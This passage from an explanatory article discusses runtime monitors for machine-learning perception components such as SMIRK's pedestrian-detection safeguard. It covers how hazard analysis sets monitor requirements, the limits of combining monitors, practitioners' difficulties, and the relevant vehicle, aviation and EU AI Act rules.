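Another defeater that Bloomfield and colleagues raise is that engineers cannot fully verify a monitor that uses machine learning. They keep machine learning out of the monitor in their own example, because a monitor has to be more trustworthy than the component it checks. SMIRK's autoencoder is a trained network, so SMIRK's safety case has to justify two learned components.

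Engineers have reasons to doubt a monitor even before they build it. They first have to find a region of operation that is safe, useful, and easier to describe and check than the network itself. They also have to be able to detect a departure from that region in time to recover. Even then, a tiny change in the network's input may make its output jump, and the monitor raises no alarm if the output is within the permitted region before and after the jump. For example, a pedestrian's estimated position could jump from one side of the road to the other, although she can't have moved that fast.

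### Deriving requirements from hazards

A hazard analysis can determine the rates a monitor needs to achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets one harmless object on a collision course every 100 kilometres, and that its network mistakes one such object in 1,000 for a pedestrian. Without a monitor, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 100,000 kilometres. If the limit from the hazard analysis is once every million kilometres, the monitor has to catch at least 90 per cent of the mistakes.

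The other hazard limits the false alarm rate. If the monitor may cause the car to miss at most one additional pedestrian in 200, it can reject at most 0.5 per cent of correct detections. If SMIRK's rates per image held for whole encounters, its cage would meet the first requirement but not the second.

Borg and colleagues adapted most of their numbers from earlier work on pedestrian detection rather than deriving them in this way. They took the required accuracy of 93 per cent from an example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning, and checked that it was workable in their simulator. Their limit allowed pedestrians within 50 metres to be missed in 7 per cent of images, so the cage could raise the miss rate from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent and still be well within it.

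However, what the cage examines depends on the hazard. The researchers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a cube was too small a part of the image to affect the result. They then tried three ways of isolating the detected object, and the best was to stretch the contents of its bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The autoencoder came from an open-source library, so the cage combines a reusable method with choices made for one hazard.

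### Combining monitors with different blind spots

The whole-image autoencoder could detect nightfall and the cropped one could detect a cone, so a car might benefit from both. How much a second monitor adds depends on whether it catches failures that the first one misses.

Suppose two monitors each catch 80 per cent of a network's errors and raise false alarms on 2 per cent of its correct outputs, and the system responds if either raises an alarm. Together they catch 96 per cent of the errors if their misses are independent, but only 80 per cent if they miss exactly the same errors. Their combined false alarm rate could be from 2 to 4 per cent. Without evidence about how much their misses and false alarms overlap, engineers writing a cautious safety case can therefore claim only the 80 per cent detection rate of a single monitor, but have to allow for twice its false alarm rate.

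Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point about sensors. If five sensors are each right 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the majority is right 99.1 per cent of the time. But if none of them learned to recognise a certain object, they may all miss it. Heavy rain is less of a problem here because it probably affects the sensors differently, so the system can detect that they disagree.

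Engineers who want to claim that a second monitor makes a system safer have to count the errors that both monitors miss. They can also design the monitors to fail for different reasons, for instance by basing one of them on a different sensor or a written rule.

### After an update or a change in the surroundings

A better network can still make a monitored car less safe, so engineers have to test the network and its monitor together after each update and compare how many dangerous errors get past both.

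The extra work depends on the type of monitor. One type that Bloomfield and colleagues describe is part of the network, which learns to output a confidence value c along with each prediction P. During training, the developers replace the prediction with

cP + (1 − c)T

where T is the right answer. A low c moves the result towards the right answer, so the network benefits from a low c when its own prediction is likely to be wrong. A penalty for low values stops it from choosing a low c every time. The resulting c is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing. They have to do so again whenever the network changes, which Bloomfield and colleagues say may be impractical for some applications.

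Another type of monitor treats the network as a black box. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, mainly changing the features that matter most to the network, and measures how often the network gives the same answer. Engineers can keep this monitor when the network changes, although they still need evidence that it works with the new version. But it is unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar surroundings, because a network can give the same wrong answer for every copy of an unfamiliar image.

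Testing a monitor also requires more labelled images as the network improves. To measure a detection rate of about 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about 385 independent examples of the network's errors. Collecting that many takes about 38,500 labelled images if the network errs on one image in 100, and nearly four million if it errs on one in 10,000.

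The surroundings can change even if the network doesn't, and a change in how often the monitor raises an alarm is one warning sign. If SMIRK's cage were in real cars, a jump in rejections like the one between its two tests could mean that the cars had started to encounter people in unfamiliar clothes. A steady alarm rate is less informative, because the monitor raises no alarm for the errors it misses.

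Sometimes the right answer becomes known soon after a model makes a prediction. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, a car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can check the prediction a few seconds later. Engineers could use such checks to measure how many errors a monitor misses while the system is in service. This does not work for pedestrians the car never detects.

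### What practitioners find hard

The practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* also had more mundane problems. The ten interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer, a safety manager and two academic researchers. The companies in the study worked on cars, telecommunications, industrial cameras and small connected devices.

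Four interviewees could see only a network's inputs and outputs. One said that a supplier would not share the details, to protect its intellectual property. A carmaker in this position cannot build a monitor that reads the network's internal activity, and would find it harder to work out how the network fails.

Five of the interviewees had difficulty choosing what to measure and where to set the limits. Networks often supply a confidence score, but the interviewees did not know what score would show that an answer was right. The study recommends relating the score to measured performance before using the score in a monitor.

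Computing power was another constraint, because a monitor in a car has to share a small computer with other software or run on a separate device. One interviewee also observed that a second check blocks some correct detections, as happened with SMIRK's construction worker.

Interviewees objected to making the monitor responsible for all safety. One complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead". If only the monitor counts as safety-critical, engineers also have to prove that faults in the network's software cannot interfere with the monitor, which complicates the design. The study recommends dividing the safety requirements between the monitor and the network, which could allow a simpler and faster monitor. SMIRK partly does this, since its network must meet its own performance requirements.

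Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and contacts at the companies suggested the participants. But from the answers, a tailored monitor seems to depend on contracts as well as engineering. A carmaker that buys its network may need the supplier to provide failure data and announce every update.

### What the rules require

The main standards and laws require manufacturers to control the risks of a particular system. A monitor is one way to do that, but none of them explicitly requires a separate monitor designed for each ML component.

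For road vehicles, the older standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera network failing to recognise a pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, as Borg and colleagues explain it, engineers look for conditions that could trigger such a hazard, judge the risk and modify the system if the risk is too high. Adding a monitor is one possible modification. The standard also requires manufacturers to watch for new risks after release, but they can do this by collecting data from their vehicles, without installing a monitor that intervenes in each one.

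ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers both the safety argument for an AI system and the measures to keep the system safe in operation, but leaves the choice of architecture to the manufacturer. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to requiring a tailored monitor. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under this guidance, applicants should monitor whether a component's inputs stay within the limits for which its performance holds, and whether its outputs stay within their specified performance. Those limits are specific to one component and its operational design domain, so engineers have to set them for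 each system even if the systems share monitoring software.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes noticing anomalies, overriding an output and stopping the system. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 15 requires the same systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. A run-time monitor could help a provider comply with both articles, but neither requires one.

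These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the management of road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

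Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, so Articles 14 and 15 do not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. The carmaker's emergency brake will therefore depend mainly on vehicle regulations and on the safety case its engineers can defend.

### Tailored monitors and shared tools

Tailoring takes a lot of work. SMIRK and its safety case took several companies and research institutes a two-year project, although the brake handles only one pedestrian at a time on an empty road in good weather. The case has 34 pieces of documentation, and the data take up 185 gigabytes. These figures cover the whole learned component, so the cage accounts for only part of the work. Borg and colleagues published everything under an open-source licence so that others could reuse it.

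The National Academies, which advise the US government, want more of this work shared. Their research agenda lists ten gaps and calls for tools for specifying and collecting training data, public benchmarks, and general methods for representing and calibrating uncertainty. Engineers now often have to invent a new way to express uncertainty for each complicated prediction, such as the paths of all the people and vehicles around a car.

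But the same agenda also calls for metrics and guardrails for particular tasks and operating scenarios, because general performance metrics are usually not enough to judge safety. These two aims fit together if the shared tools leave room for local information. The proposed benchmarks would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. The risk from a component would then be

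risk = sum over all scenarios of (frequency × probability of failure × harm)

Two carmakers could use the same benchmark to measure how often their systems fail in each scenario, then weight the results by how often their own vehicles meet that scenario. A pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars would count for more for a city delivery van than for a lorry that drives mostly on motorways. Each maker would still have to collect data on how often its vehicles meet each scenario, and check that the benchmark includes the situations they will meet.

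Calibration can be divided in a similar way. For simple predictions, the National Academies describe standard methods with one or two adjustable numbers, so a developer can fit them to a new system with very little data. No such general method exists for complex predictions. Until one does, each team has to develop its own calibration method as well as its own hazard analysis, though only the hazard analysis clearly needs to be specific to the system.
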